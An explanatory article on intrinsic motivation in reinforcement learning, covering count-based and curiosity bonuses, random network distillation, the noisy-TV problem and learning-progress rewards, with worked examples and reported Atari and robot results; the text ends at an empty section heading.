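# Intrinsic motivation and learning progress in reinforcement learning, and whether agents can generate their own rewards

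## Rewards, exploration and three ways an agent can supply its own signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that arrives after each action, such as points in a video game, or 1 for a passed test and 0 for a failed one. People normally write a new rule for each task to produce this number. Since the early 1990s, researchers studying intrinsic motivation have worked on agents that compute part or all of the reward from their own experience, for instance from how unfamiliar an observation is or how fast their predictions are improving. Some later systems also choose their own goals, some learn the rule that rewards them, and some language models grade their own answers. The main question throughout this research is how much of the reward an agent can supply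 in these ways and how much has to come from outside.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the standard account of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. Often the agent sees only part of the state, and what it receives is then called an observation. Everything outside the agent is the environment, whose behavior is described by the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. The agent usually starts without knowing these probabilities. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what they will observe after an action, while others learn only which actions lead to reward.

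Three further terms recur everywhere. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability for each action in each state. The discounted return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the average return the agent gets if it starts there and follows a given policy.

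Suppose an agent is in a corridor of three cells with an exit beyond the third. It can step left or right, and a step left from the first cell leaves it where it is. Stepping through the exit earns 1 and ends the episode, while every other step earns 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always steps right from the first cell collects 0, 0 and 1, a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Under this policy, the three cells have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An agent that flips a coin at every step reaches the exit later on average, so the same cells have lower values of about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74. Under both policies, the values rise towards the exit. A step right from the first cell earns nothing, but it leads to a cell with a higher value, so the agent can learn to prefer it.

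### Why sparse reward defeats random exploration

None of this works until the agent has reached the exit at least once. That is easy in the corridor, where a coin-flipping agent starting in the first cell reaches the exit after twelve steps on average.

Suppose a locked door has a keypad with two buttons and opens only after 20 correct presses in a row. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so random pressing succeeds about once in a million attempts. At ten attempts a second, the average wait is 29 hours. With 40 presses, it is about 3,500 years. The agent also can't learn from its failures, because every return is zero until the first success. An attempt with 19 correct presses gets the same reward as an attempt with none. The agent has no reason to prefer either button, so its policy stays random and its chance of success doesn't improve.

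Reward that arrives so rarely is called sparse, and it is common because it is often the most natural way to specify what one wants. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else is convenient to define but extremely sparse. The usual example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms and picks up keys and torches. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019), the player is rewarded only for finding an object or reaching the exit of a room, and each takes a long run of specific actions. Simple exploration methods, such as taking a random action every so often, almost never get that far.

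One remedy is to reward partial progress. If each correct press earned a reward and the keypad cleared at the first mistake, an agent that remembered its results would need at most 21 attempts. But someone who knew the code would have to set this up. Aubret and colleagues make the same point about navigation. To reward an agent for each step along the shortest path, the designers must compute that path, which is the problem they wanted the agent to solve. Partial rewards can also mislead. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and may find ways to capture them while losing the game.

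Learned values help a little. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes methods that use a rise in predicted return as a reward, so an agent can learn before a long task ends. But the agent has to base its predictions on rewards it has already received, and at the keypad it has received none.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward is reward that the task or its designers set, such as the 1 for opening the door. Intrinsic reward is reward that the agent computes from its own experience or internal state. Most systems add them:

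r = r_ext + β·r_int

The number β sets the weight of the intrinsic part, and choosing it well is itself a problem. The notation varies. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) puts β on the extrinsic term and α on the intrinsic one, while Yu and colleagues use weights of λ and 1 − λ.

Intrinsic reward can use information that the extrinsic reward does not reflect, but only if the environment contains that information. Suppose the agent at the keypad gets a small bonus for any observation it has rarely had before. If the keypad shows only the presses already made, the bonus can at most stop the agent from repeating attempts, which halves the average search to about 524,000 attempts. The bonus helps more if the keypad also lights one lamp for each correct press before the first mistake, even though the lamps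 carry no reward of their own. Lighting four lamps earns the bonus until that sight becomes familiar, and then the agent has to light five, so the bonus leads it through the code one press at a time.

Definitions of intrinsic motivation emphasize different things. The 2022 survey by Aubret and colleagues adopts one from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, in which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of their meaning. An extrinsic reward, by contrast, is a fixed function that ignores the agent's past experience. The open door is worth 1 every time, whereas the bonus for five lamps fades. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires the agent to compute intrinsic reward only from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment.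 Counting lit lamps meets this requirement, but reading the code from the keypad's memory and scoring each press against it does not.

### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary comes from psychology. Clark Hull's drive theory, an influential mid-twentieth-century account of motivation, held that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through things the animal has learned to associate with them. Barto reviews evidence that this theory was incomplete. Under some conditions, hungry rats preferred exploring unfamiliar spaces to eating, and would cross electrified grids to reach those spaces. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any food or water as a reward, and the term "intrinsic motivation" apparently goes back to his 1950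 paper on them. Learned association explained such behaviour poorly, because children explore very soon after birth, and because a learned reward loses its force unless the original one keeps following it, while the appeal of exploring does not wear off in that way.

Daniel Berlyne probably had the most to say about which experiences are rewarding in themselves. He named novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, and thought that moderate amounts appeal most because too little is boring and too much is off-putting. In a 1957 experiment that fits this view, William Dember and colleagues put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. The vertical stripes flicker past a running rat, which makes them the more complex pattern. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later moved to the vertical one, while rats that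 first preferred the vertical loop rarely switched. The preferred level of complexity seems to rise with experience, an idea that returns in computational work on learning progress.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan grouped findings of this kind as intrinsic motivation and built a theory of human motivation on them. They describe intrinsic motivation, in a phrase Barto quotes, as "doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". Ryan and Deci (2000) argue in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* that extrinsic motivation varies considerably in how autonomous it is.

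In 2004 Barto, Singh and Chentanez brought the distinction into reinforcement learning in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*. They acknowledged that Jürgen Schmidhuber had built forms of artificial curiosity more than a decade earlier. They objected that engineers craft a new reward function, in effect a new motivational system, for every problem, whereas an animal uses one for everything. They proposed a general intrinsic reward that would lead an agent to build up reusable skills, and tested it in a simulated playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on. A random agent would seldom make this happen, because the agent needs the light on to tell the blocks apart. The intrinsic reward was the degree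 of surprise at a salient event, such as the light coming on. It was meant to fade as the event became routine, so that the agent would move on to something harder.

Researchers have disagreed about the purpose of this kind of reward ever since. Barto contrasts Schmidhuber's view that it serves to improve a world model with his own view that it serves to build competence in controlling the environment.

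### Inside the head, but not self-chosen

Barto and colleagues reject the reading of "intrinsic" as "inside the agent" and "extrinsic" as "outside". A pat on the head is an external event, but the signal that makes an animal repeat what it did comes from its brain, which also takes account of blood sugar, memories and accumulated knowledge. They call the component that turns all this into reward the critic, and write that it "is in an animal's head". In their model all reward is in that sense intrinsic, and what psychologists call extrinsic reward is the part that external events trigger directly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the boundary of the body cannot separate the two kinds of motivation. Hunger, for example, arises inside the animal, but eating to relieve it is extrinsically motivated.

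This is compatible with *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which places the reward outside the agent, because the textbook uses "agent" to mean only the part that learns and decides. The agent's boundary is the limit of its control, which may lie well inside the body. The textbook treats the computation of reward as external because it defines the task, and so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

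An agent can therefore compute its own reward without having chosen what earns it. A robot that counts how often it has seen each room, and rewards itself for visiting the rare ones, computes that reward entirely in its own memory. But its designers chose to make rare rooms rewarding, much as evolution settled what an animal finds rewarding. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that there is no hard line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. On their account, rewarded behaviours differ in how directly they contribute to reproductive success, with eating among the most direct and play among the least.

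### Three senses of "generating its own reward"

The phrase covers three arrangements, which differ in what the designers leave open.

In the most common of the three, the designers fix a formula and the agent's experience supplies the inputs. The bonus for unfamiliar lamp patterns works this way. The agent can earn more by seeking out new patterns, but it can't change whether new patterns are rewarded.

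Or the agent may choose the goal while a fixed test, supplied by the designers, decides whether it has succeeded. Aubret and colleagues define a goal as a target paired with a reward function that scores the agent against that target. An agent at the keypad might pick "light seven lamps" and receive 1 if seven lamps are lit. Researchers call an agent that sets its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them autotelic. Such an agent can waste its time on trivial or impossible goals, but it cannot pass the test for seven lamps by lighting three if the test measures what it should.

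The third possibility is that the reward function itself changes. A search procedure may try many reward functions, as Singh and colleagues do in simulated evolution, or a learning algorithm may fit one to data. Yu and colleagues describe systems in which a language model writes the reward function or judges the results. If training also alters the judging model, the standard of success changes along with the behaviour it is supposed to measure. At the keypad, the agent might learn to count lit lamps as progress towards the door, which would help it, or to count something unrelated to the door. The textbook's condition that reward lie beyond the agent's control is hardest to meet here, but it can also fail under the other two arrangements if the agent can reach the machinery that computes the score.

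The following sections fall under these three senses, with some overlap. Rewards for novelty and surprise, for a better predictive model, and for control and varied skills all use a fixed formula, as does the sum that combines them with the task reward. Some agents choose what to attempt, often guided by a formula. These include agents that practise the goals on which they are improving fastest and language models that set their own tasks. Learned reward functions and language models that grade their own answers are cases of a changing reward function, which gives the agent the most influence over its own score. The safety of agents that explore and choose their own goals involves all three senses.

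## Rewards for novelty and surprise

To compute the bonus for unfamiliar lamp patterns at the keypad, the agent only needs to count how often it has seen each pattern. Counting is of little use for images, which rarely repeat exactly, so researchers have tried other measures of unfamiliarity. Each of the resulting bonuses fails in a different way.

### Counting visits

If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a count-based bonus is

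r_int = β / √N(s)

With a bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, the agent earns β on its first visit, β/2 on its fourth and β/10 on its hundredth. The statistical uncertainty in an estimate also shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the bonus reflects how much the agent still has to learn about the state.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this to images with a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images seen so far. Suppose the model gives an image probability ρ, and would give it ρ′ after seeing it once more. If these were plain frequencies, with the image making up N̂ of n̂ observations, then

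ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model assigns an image a probability of ρ = 0.04. If one more sighting raises this to 0.0495, the pseudo-count is 4, the same as for an image seen 4 times in 100. If the probability rises only to 0.042, the pseudo-count is about 19. A large increase therefore indicates an unfamiliar image. Because the model also learns from similar images, an image the agent has never seen can still have a pseudo-count above zero.

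How well the method works depends on the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. If the model always moved 1% of the way towards its latest image, the formula would give an image with ρ = 0.04 a pseudo-count of about 4 however often the agent saw it, so the bonus would never fade.

### Prediction error in learned features

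Another approach gives the agent a bonus equal to its world model's prediction error. Researchers usually call this curiosity. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains why predicting pixels is a poor choice. An agent watching leaves in a breeze would never manage to predict each leaf's position, so it would stay curious about leaves that have no effect on it.

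Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) makes its predictions in a learned feature space. An encoder φ turns each image into a list of 288 numbers. An inverse model receives the lists for two successive images and guesses which action came between them. Training on this guess teaches the encoder to keep whatever reveals the agent's actions, and gives it no reason to keep the leaves. A forward model then predicts the next list from the current one and the action, and its error is the bonus:

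r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale. Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room 3D maze with a reward of 1 for finding a vest. When the shortest route to the vest was 270 steps, an agent without a bonus failed and the ICM agent learned to reach it every time. At 350 steps, ICM scored perfectly in 66% of runs, while an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels never succeeded. They ran each method only three times.

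### Agents with no other reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with forward-prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two simulated-robot tasks and two 3D mazes. They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because knowing when a game ends reveals part of the task. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

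The curiosity-driven agents outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-model features, and in 70% when they used features from a fixed random network. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. An agent playing 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

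Random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games, such as *Atlantis*, the curious agent scored below it. Inverse-model features can also leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. Burda and colleagues suggest that the good scores arose because designers arrange their games so that progress brings new sights. In *Breakout*, each broken brick makes the pattern less predictable, while losing brings back the familiar opening wall. If they are right, the game designers still supplied much of the guidance.

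### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND) drops the world model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The target f has random weights that never change. The predictor f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and the bonus for an observation x is its error:

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

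The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the predictor copies them well only for images like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image. If the predictor learned to copy the target on every image, the bonus would end too early. Burda and colleagues checked for this with handwritten digits, training the predictor on zeros mixed with varying amounts of another digit. Its error on new examples of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training set grew, so training on zeros alone was not enough for the predictor to copy the target well on other digits.

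RND has odd side effects. Once the agent had collected every reward it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, possibly because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. The agent also plans poorly over long stretches. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each door uses up a key. To open the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier ones shut and forgo their immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, so the agent rarely found this strategy.

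### Why the reward keeps changing

Extrinsic reward does not depend on the agent's past, so the agent can refine its value estimates over many visits. A count bonus shrinks with every visit, so values learned early soon become too high. The agent also can't predict the bonus from the room alone, because the amount depends on its whole history. With the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), the bonus also drifts because the module's features change during training.

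Both papers by Burda and colleagues keep the bonus on a steady scale by dividing it by a running estimate of the spread of its returns. RND also learns separate value estimates for the bonus and the score. The bonus still fades, and it can fade too soon. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and moved it to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319. After further training there on curiosity alone, it covered only 98. The agent couldn't get past one hard spot and could already predict everything up to that point, so it received almost no bonus and its policy slowly decayed.

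### Episodic memory

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, introduced a bonus that renews itself. Their agent starts each episode, such as one play of a game, with an empty memory and stores the features f(x) of every observation. An observation earns a large bonus if it differs from everything in the current episode, even if the agent has seen it thousands of times before:

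r_epi = 1 / (√(Σ K(f(x), f_i)) + c)

The sum runs over the nearest stored features f_i. The similarity K is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones, so the sum is an approximate count of near-repeats. The small constant c prevents division by zero. The agent then multiplies the result by a long-term factor α, which is the RND error rescaled so that its average is 1:

r_int = r_epi · min(max(α, 1), 5)

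Things that are new over the agent's whole lifetime can earn up to five times as much. As that novelty wears off, the multiplier falls to 1 and the episodic bonus remains, so the agent still has a reason to return to a familiar room that it has not fully explored. This bonus also depends on history, so the agent receives its last bonus as an input and keeps a memory of the episode. To stop a permanent bonus from distorting the final behaviour, Badia and colleagues train 32 policies in one network, each with its own bonus weight β, including one with β = 0 that pursues only the score.

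Never Give Up divides its practice equally among the 32 policies. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a controller that favours whichever policies have recently earned the highest game scores. The agent still computes its own bonus, but how much it explores depends on the game score. The bonus and the score also have separate value networks. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last, *Skiing*.

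### Scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*

| Bonus | Score | Frames | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | 6,600 (one run) | 100 million | Bellemare and colleagues |
| None | 2,497 | about 2 billion | Burda and colleagues |
| Forward-prediction error | 400 | about 2 billion | Burda and colleagues |
| RND | 8,152 | about 2 billion | Burda and colleagues |
| RND, more parallel games | 10,070 | 16 billion | Burda and colleagues |
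| RND in a stronger agent | 10,400 | 35 billion | Badia and colleagues |
| Never Give Up | 10,400 | 35 billion | Badia and colleagues |

All the scores except the first are averages, and the average human score is 4,753. The pseudo-count agent consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero. One RND run visited all 24 rooms and reached 17,500 points. The frame counts differ too much for a fair ranking of the bonuses. At 60 frames a second, 35 billion frames is about 18 years of play.

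Episodic memory did not raise the average score in this game, but it helped in *Pitfall!*, another game with very sparse rewards. Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points there, while the same base agent with RND alone scored just below zero.

Later work has cut the amount of experience needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that an agent called MEME averaged 87,793 points on *Bank Heist* after 1 billion frames, against 17,274 for Agent57 after 90 billion. On *Alien*, Agent57 still scored higher after its longer run, with 252,890 against 83,683. Other work changes the bonus itself. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces RND's fixed target output with samples from a normal distribution to make the bonuses more consistent. Go-Explore, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), first searches for a solution and then trains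 a policy to imitate it under random disturbances.

### The noisy-TV problem

Surprise can persist for two reasons, which a coin makes easy to separate. Let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, let p be the true chance of heads, and let q be the world model's forecast. The expected squared error is

E[(x − q)²] = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which shrinks to zero as the agent sees more flips. The second is irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which stays at 0.25 for a fair coin. A reward for prediction error includes both terms. An unexplored corridor may give a larger bonus at first, but that bonus falls towards zero while the coin's stays at 0.25. The usual thought experiment uses a television showing static instead of a coin. A world model that is too simple, or that lacks information about the relevant part of its environment, also makes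 errors that never go away, even without true randomness.

The problem has appeared in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Burda and colleagues made the game occasionally repeat an agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Their forward-prediction agent, the one that scored 400, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because, near the boundary, it could never predict whether one more step would take it across.

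Noise that is always present, such as static over a fixed part of every image, adds about the same bonus everywhere. It obscures the useful differences between places but doesn't favour any action. If the agent can switch the noise on by pressing a button, however, it earns an extra bonus every time it does so.

Controllable features cope well with constant noise. When Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the image with static, ICM still achieved a perfect score in the maze with the vest 270 steps away, while the pixel-predicting agent struggled with a task it had solved without the static. The static contains no information about the agent's action, so the encoder can ignore it. Never Give Up passed a similar test in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step. It explored the mazes branch by branch with trained features, but only moved back and forth between two positions when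 the features were untrained. An RND agent also failed to explore.

RND's target is deterministic, which removes the coin-flip error from the formula, but RND still fails because the supply of new images is practically endless. A wall of 100 cells in five colours allows about 10⁷⁰ patterns. Ordinary visit counts have the same weakness, although they avoid noisy TVs in small grid worlds, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), presumably because the agent can see every pattern often enough there.

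Noise under the agent's control is harder to filter out. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 in the farthest room. The agent never found the reward without curiosity, but with curiosity it typically learned to reach the reward every time. They then added a TV and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-model and random features, although in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the reward consistently. Inverse-model features don't filter out this noise because a change of channel reveals which action the agent took. The encoder therefore has to keep information about the picture, and the forward model can't predict the next channel.

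Another remedy is to estimate the irreducible part of the prediction error and subtract it. The world model can predict both the outcome and the variance around that prediction, and the bonus is the squared error minus the variance. For a fair coin, this averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But the model has to learn the variance from the same experience. If a light follows a complicated pattern that the model has not yet learned, it may treat the light as random, and the bonus disappears even though the pattern can still be learned.

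*Beyond Surprise* (2023) adds a memory that reconstructs the agent's surprise, and rewards only the part the memory can't reconstruct. In a maze with a noisy TV, the memory reduced the time an RND agent spent watching the TV. Performance improved moderately, 0.9 against 0.85, but no other bonus tested beat an agent without a bonus. Other methods reward improvement in prediction or disagreement among several models, and both rewards should fade when there is nothing left to learn.

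An agent that could filter out noise perfectly would still have too much to learn. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that a complete description of an environment usually takes an intractable or even infinite number of bits, so an agent that values all information equally may spend all its time learning irrelevant facts. The paper illustrates this with Ronald Howard's 1966 observation that losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable.

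## Rewards for improvement of a predictive model

In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber built an agent that received a bonus for prediction error, and a year later he proposed rewarding the fall in that error instead. Researchers call this rate of improvement "learning progress". An agent makes no learning progress in a familiar corridor, where its error is already low, or in front of a noisy TV, where its error never falls.

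### Three places compared

Suppose an agent visits a corridor it knows, a puzzle it is starting to understand and a screen of static, then updates its world model on what it saw. In the table below, the surprise reward is the model's error before the update, and the last two columns show two ways to measure progress.

| Place | Error before | Error after | Surprise reward | Fall in error | Fall in log error |
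|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known corridor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Static | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The surprise reward ranks the static first. Both progress rewards go entirely to the puzzle, with 0.69 being the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.40.

The two progress rewards fade differently. If further updates halve the puzzle's error to 0.20, 0.10 and then 0.05, the plain difference gives rewards of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, while the log version gives 0.69 each time. The log reward stops only when the error levels off, perhaps at 0.01 because of sensor noise. Its total is still limited, since reducing the error from 0.80 to 0.01 gives log(80), or about 4.4, however many updates it takes.

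This limit depends on counting losses as well as gains. With a signed reward, if the model forgets the puzzle and relearns it, the agent loses as much reward as it later regains. If the reward ignored losses, the agent could gain reward by repeatedly relearning the same thing.

### Schmidhuber's versions

Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, describes two implementations from 1991. In one, a second network estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are, and the agent earns reward when that reliability rises. In the other, the second network predicts how much the next round of training will change the world model's output, and the reward is the absolute size of the predicted change. Training on static keeps changing the world model in different directions, but these changes add up to very little in the long run. The second network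 can learn this, so the reward for static fades. Because this implementation uses the absolute size of the change, it also rewards changes that make the model worse.

The agent can also learn where to expect progress. Schmidhuber imagines a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box, so it can seek out progress in places it has never visited.

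His later theory replaces prediction error with a general cost C, which measures how badly a model p accounts for the agent's history h:

r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both models must be scored on the same history, including the newest observation. Otherwise the new model might look better only because its data were easier to predict.

In the compression version, C is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus every correction to its predictions. Suppose a lamp has alternated between on and off for 1,000 steps, so that storing the record directly takes 1,000 bits. Once the agent learns the pattern, a rule of perhaps 30 bits reproduces the whole record, and the agent receives a reward of 970. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes about 1,000 bits both before and after learning, so the agent receives no reward. Counting the length of the model matters because a model that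 memorised the flips would predict them perfectly but save no space.

What counts as noise depends on the learner. In Schmidhuber's example, a short program can produce the digits of π, but they look random to a learner that only collects statistics on recent digits. No general method can compute the shortest description of a history, so practical agents can only reward themselves for patterns their own models can find.

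Another obstacle is that scoring a model on the full history takes longer as the history grows. All of Schmidhuber's working systems therefore scored progress on only part of it. In the systems he built between 1997 and 2002, two modules bet on the results of small programs they had written. The winner of each bet took reward from the loser, so each module gained by finding things the other could not yet predict. Schmidhuber reports that his systems from 1991 onwards also collected external reward faster, although he tested the 1991 versions only in a toy world.

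### Comparing like with like

Learning progress is harder to measure in robots because they switch between activities. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that a robot can earn a reward just for switching if it measures progress by comparing its recent error with its error a little earlier. If it stops grasping, where its error is 0.8, and starts watching a ball, where its error is 0.1, the error appears to have fallen by 0.7 even though the robot has learned nothing.

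Comparing the error on one event before and after learning from it avoids this problem but creates another. A learner that memorises each event can reproduce it perfectly afterwards, so even a frame of static seems to show progress because its error drops from 1 to 0.

Oudeyer and colleagues instead compare errors within groups of similar situations, which the robot forms for itself. They call their algorithm Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, and it works as follows:

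1. The robot stores each experience as a list of sensor readings and action settings, together with the readings that followed. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, the algorithm cuts it in two along one sensor or action setting. It tries different cuts and picks the one that leaves the outcomes in each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor, called an expert. In the experiments, the expert finds the most similar stored experience and predicts the same outcome. When a region splits, both halves inherit its list of past errors.
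4. After each action, the robot adds the squared prediction error to the list of the region where the action took place.
5. The region's learning progress is its average error some time ago minus its average error now:

L = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

6. To choose an action, the robot samples several candidates, looks up the region of each and takes the one whose region has the highest recent progress. It sometimes acts at random instead.

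Each average ē covers roughly the last 25 errors, and τ is typically 15. Time t counts only the visits to that region, so work on other activities does not affect the comparison. Oudeyer and colleagues had the robot in these experiments look only one action ahead, to make the effect of the reward easier to see.

### What the robots did

The first test used a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds near a toy. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. One band of frequencies made the toy move at random, so the distance was impossible to predict. Another made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. A third made the toy stop, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds and was harder to learn, but still predictable.

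The robot began by acting at random. After about 250 steps, it concentrated on the easy sounds, and once it could predict their effect, it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random. The first split had separated the easy sounds from the rest, where errors were rising at the time. Occasional random actions kept adding data on those other sounds until their region split too, which revealed that half of it was learnable.

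Oudeyer and colleagues then measured how well the curious robot predicted the effect of the harder, learnable sounds. Over 100 simulations, its error levelled off about 2.6 times sooner than a random robot's, and at a lower value. In a typical run, the curious robot's error settled at 0.09 after about 5,000 actions, while the random robot's settled at 0.096 after about 11,000. The random robot predicted better at first, because the curious one spent its early time on the easy sounds. A robot that sought the largest errors did worse than the curious one.

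They also put a Sony AIBO, a dog-shaped robot, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, bite and hit, and it could detect whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. In one run, it first looked around, then bit in all directions, then hit without looking at anything in particular. Later it looked closely at one of the objects, bit the toy that could be bitten and finally hit the other one.

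Each run on the real robot took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues trained a simulator on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran it 200 times. In 34% of the simulated runs, the robot went through the full sequence of looking around, then biting and hitting aimlessly, then biting and hitting with good aim. It reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and of successful hitting in 78%.

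The robot usually took up looking first, then biting, then hitting, which have two, three and four settings to learn. No one had written a reward for biting or hitting, so this order came from the progress rule and the structure of the task. But the designers had made the problem small by choosing three yes-or-no sensors and five action settings, and by letting every object come to rest before the next action.

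### Information gain

Another way to measure learning is by the change in what the agent believes. Let θ stand for the unknown workings of the environment, or in practice the weights of the world model. The agent starts with probabilities p(θ), the prior, and revises them to p(θ | D), the posterior, after seeing data D. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

IG = KL(p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ)) = Σ p(θ | D) · log [p(θ | D) / p(θ)]

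Suppose a lever always opens the same door, either the left or the right, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. The first pull shows which door it opens and yields log₂(2) = 1 bit, and the second pull yields nothing. Flipping a coin that the agent already knows is fair also yields nothing, although the agent could not have predicted the result.

The agent can also estimate the gain before it acts. The expected information gain is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the irreducible uncertainty, which would remain even if the agent knew θ. This is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the lever and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the fair coin.

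Information gain usually comes with better predictions, but not always. Suppose an agent considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. The coin is fair, but its first three flips all come up heads. The agent's forecast for heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8, an information gain of about 0.9 bits about the coin's bias, but its expected squared error on the next flip rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

In 1995 Schmidhuber's group used a version of this reward that compared the model's probabilities for the next event before and after learning. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large neural network because there are too many possible weights to consider. In 2016 Rein Houthooft and colleagues introduced an approximation called Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME). It replaces each weight in the world model with a bell curve that has a mean and a spread. After a new observation,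 it adjusts the curves and rewards the agent according to how much they changed. The curve for an uncertain weight can change a lot, but it hardly changes once the data have determined the weight precisely. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes methods of this kind as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images.

Ensemble disagreement is a simpler substitute. The agent trains several world models from different random starting weights, and its bonus is the variance of their predictions. If three models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the brightness of a pixel, the variance is about 0.11. In a familiar corridor, the models make the same predictions, so the bonus is zero. With static, each model learns to predict a flickering pixel's average brightness of 0.5, so the bonus also goes to zero, although the prediction errors remain.

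The agent can compute disagreement for actions it has not yet taken, because the calculation doesn't require an observed outcome. But the agent is still rewarded for watching static until the models have enough data for their predictions of it to converge. The predictions may also converge on the same wrong answer, which removes the reward for exploring further. Training several models takes more computation than training one.

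### Learning Progress Monitoring

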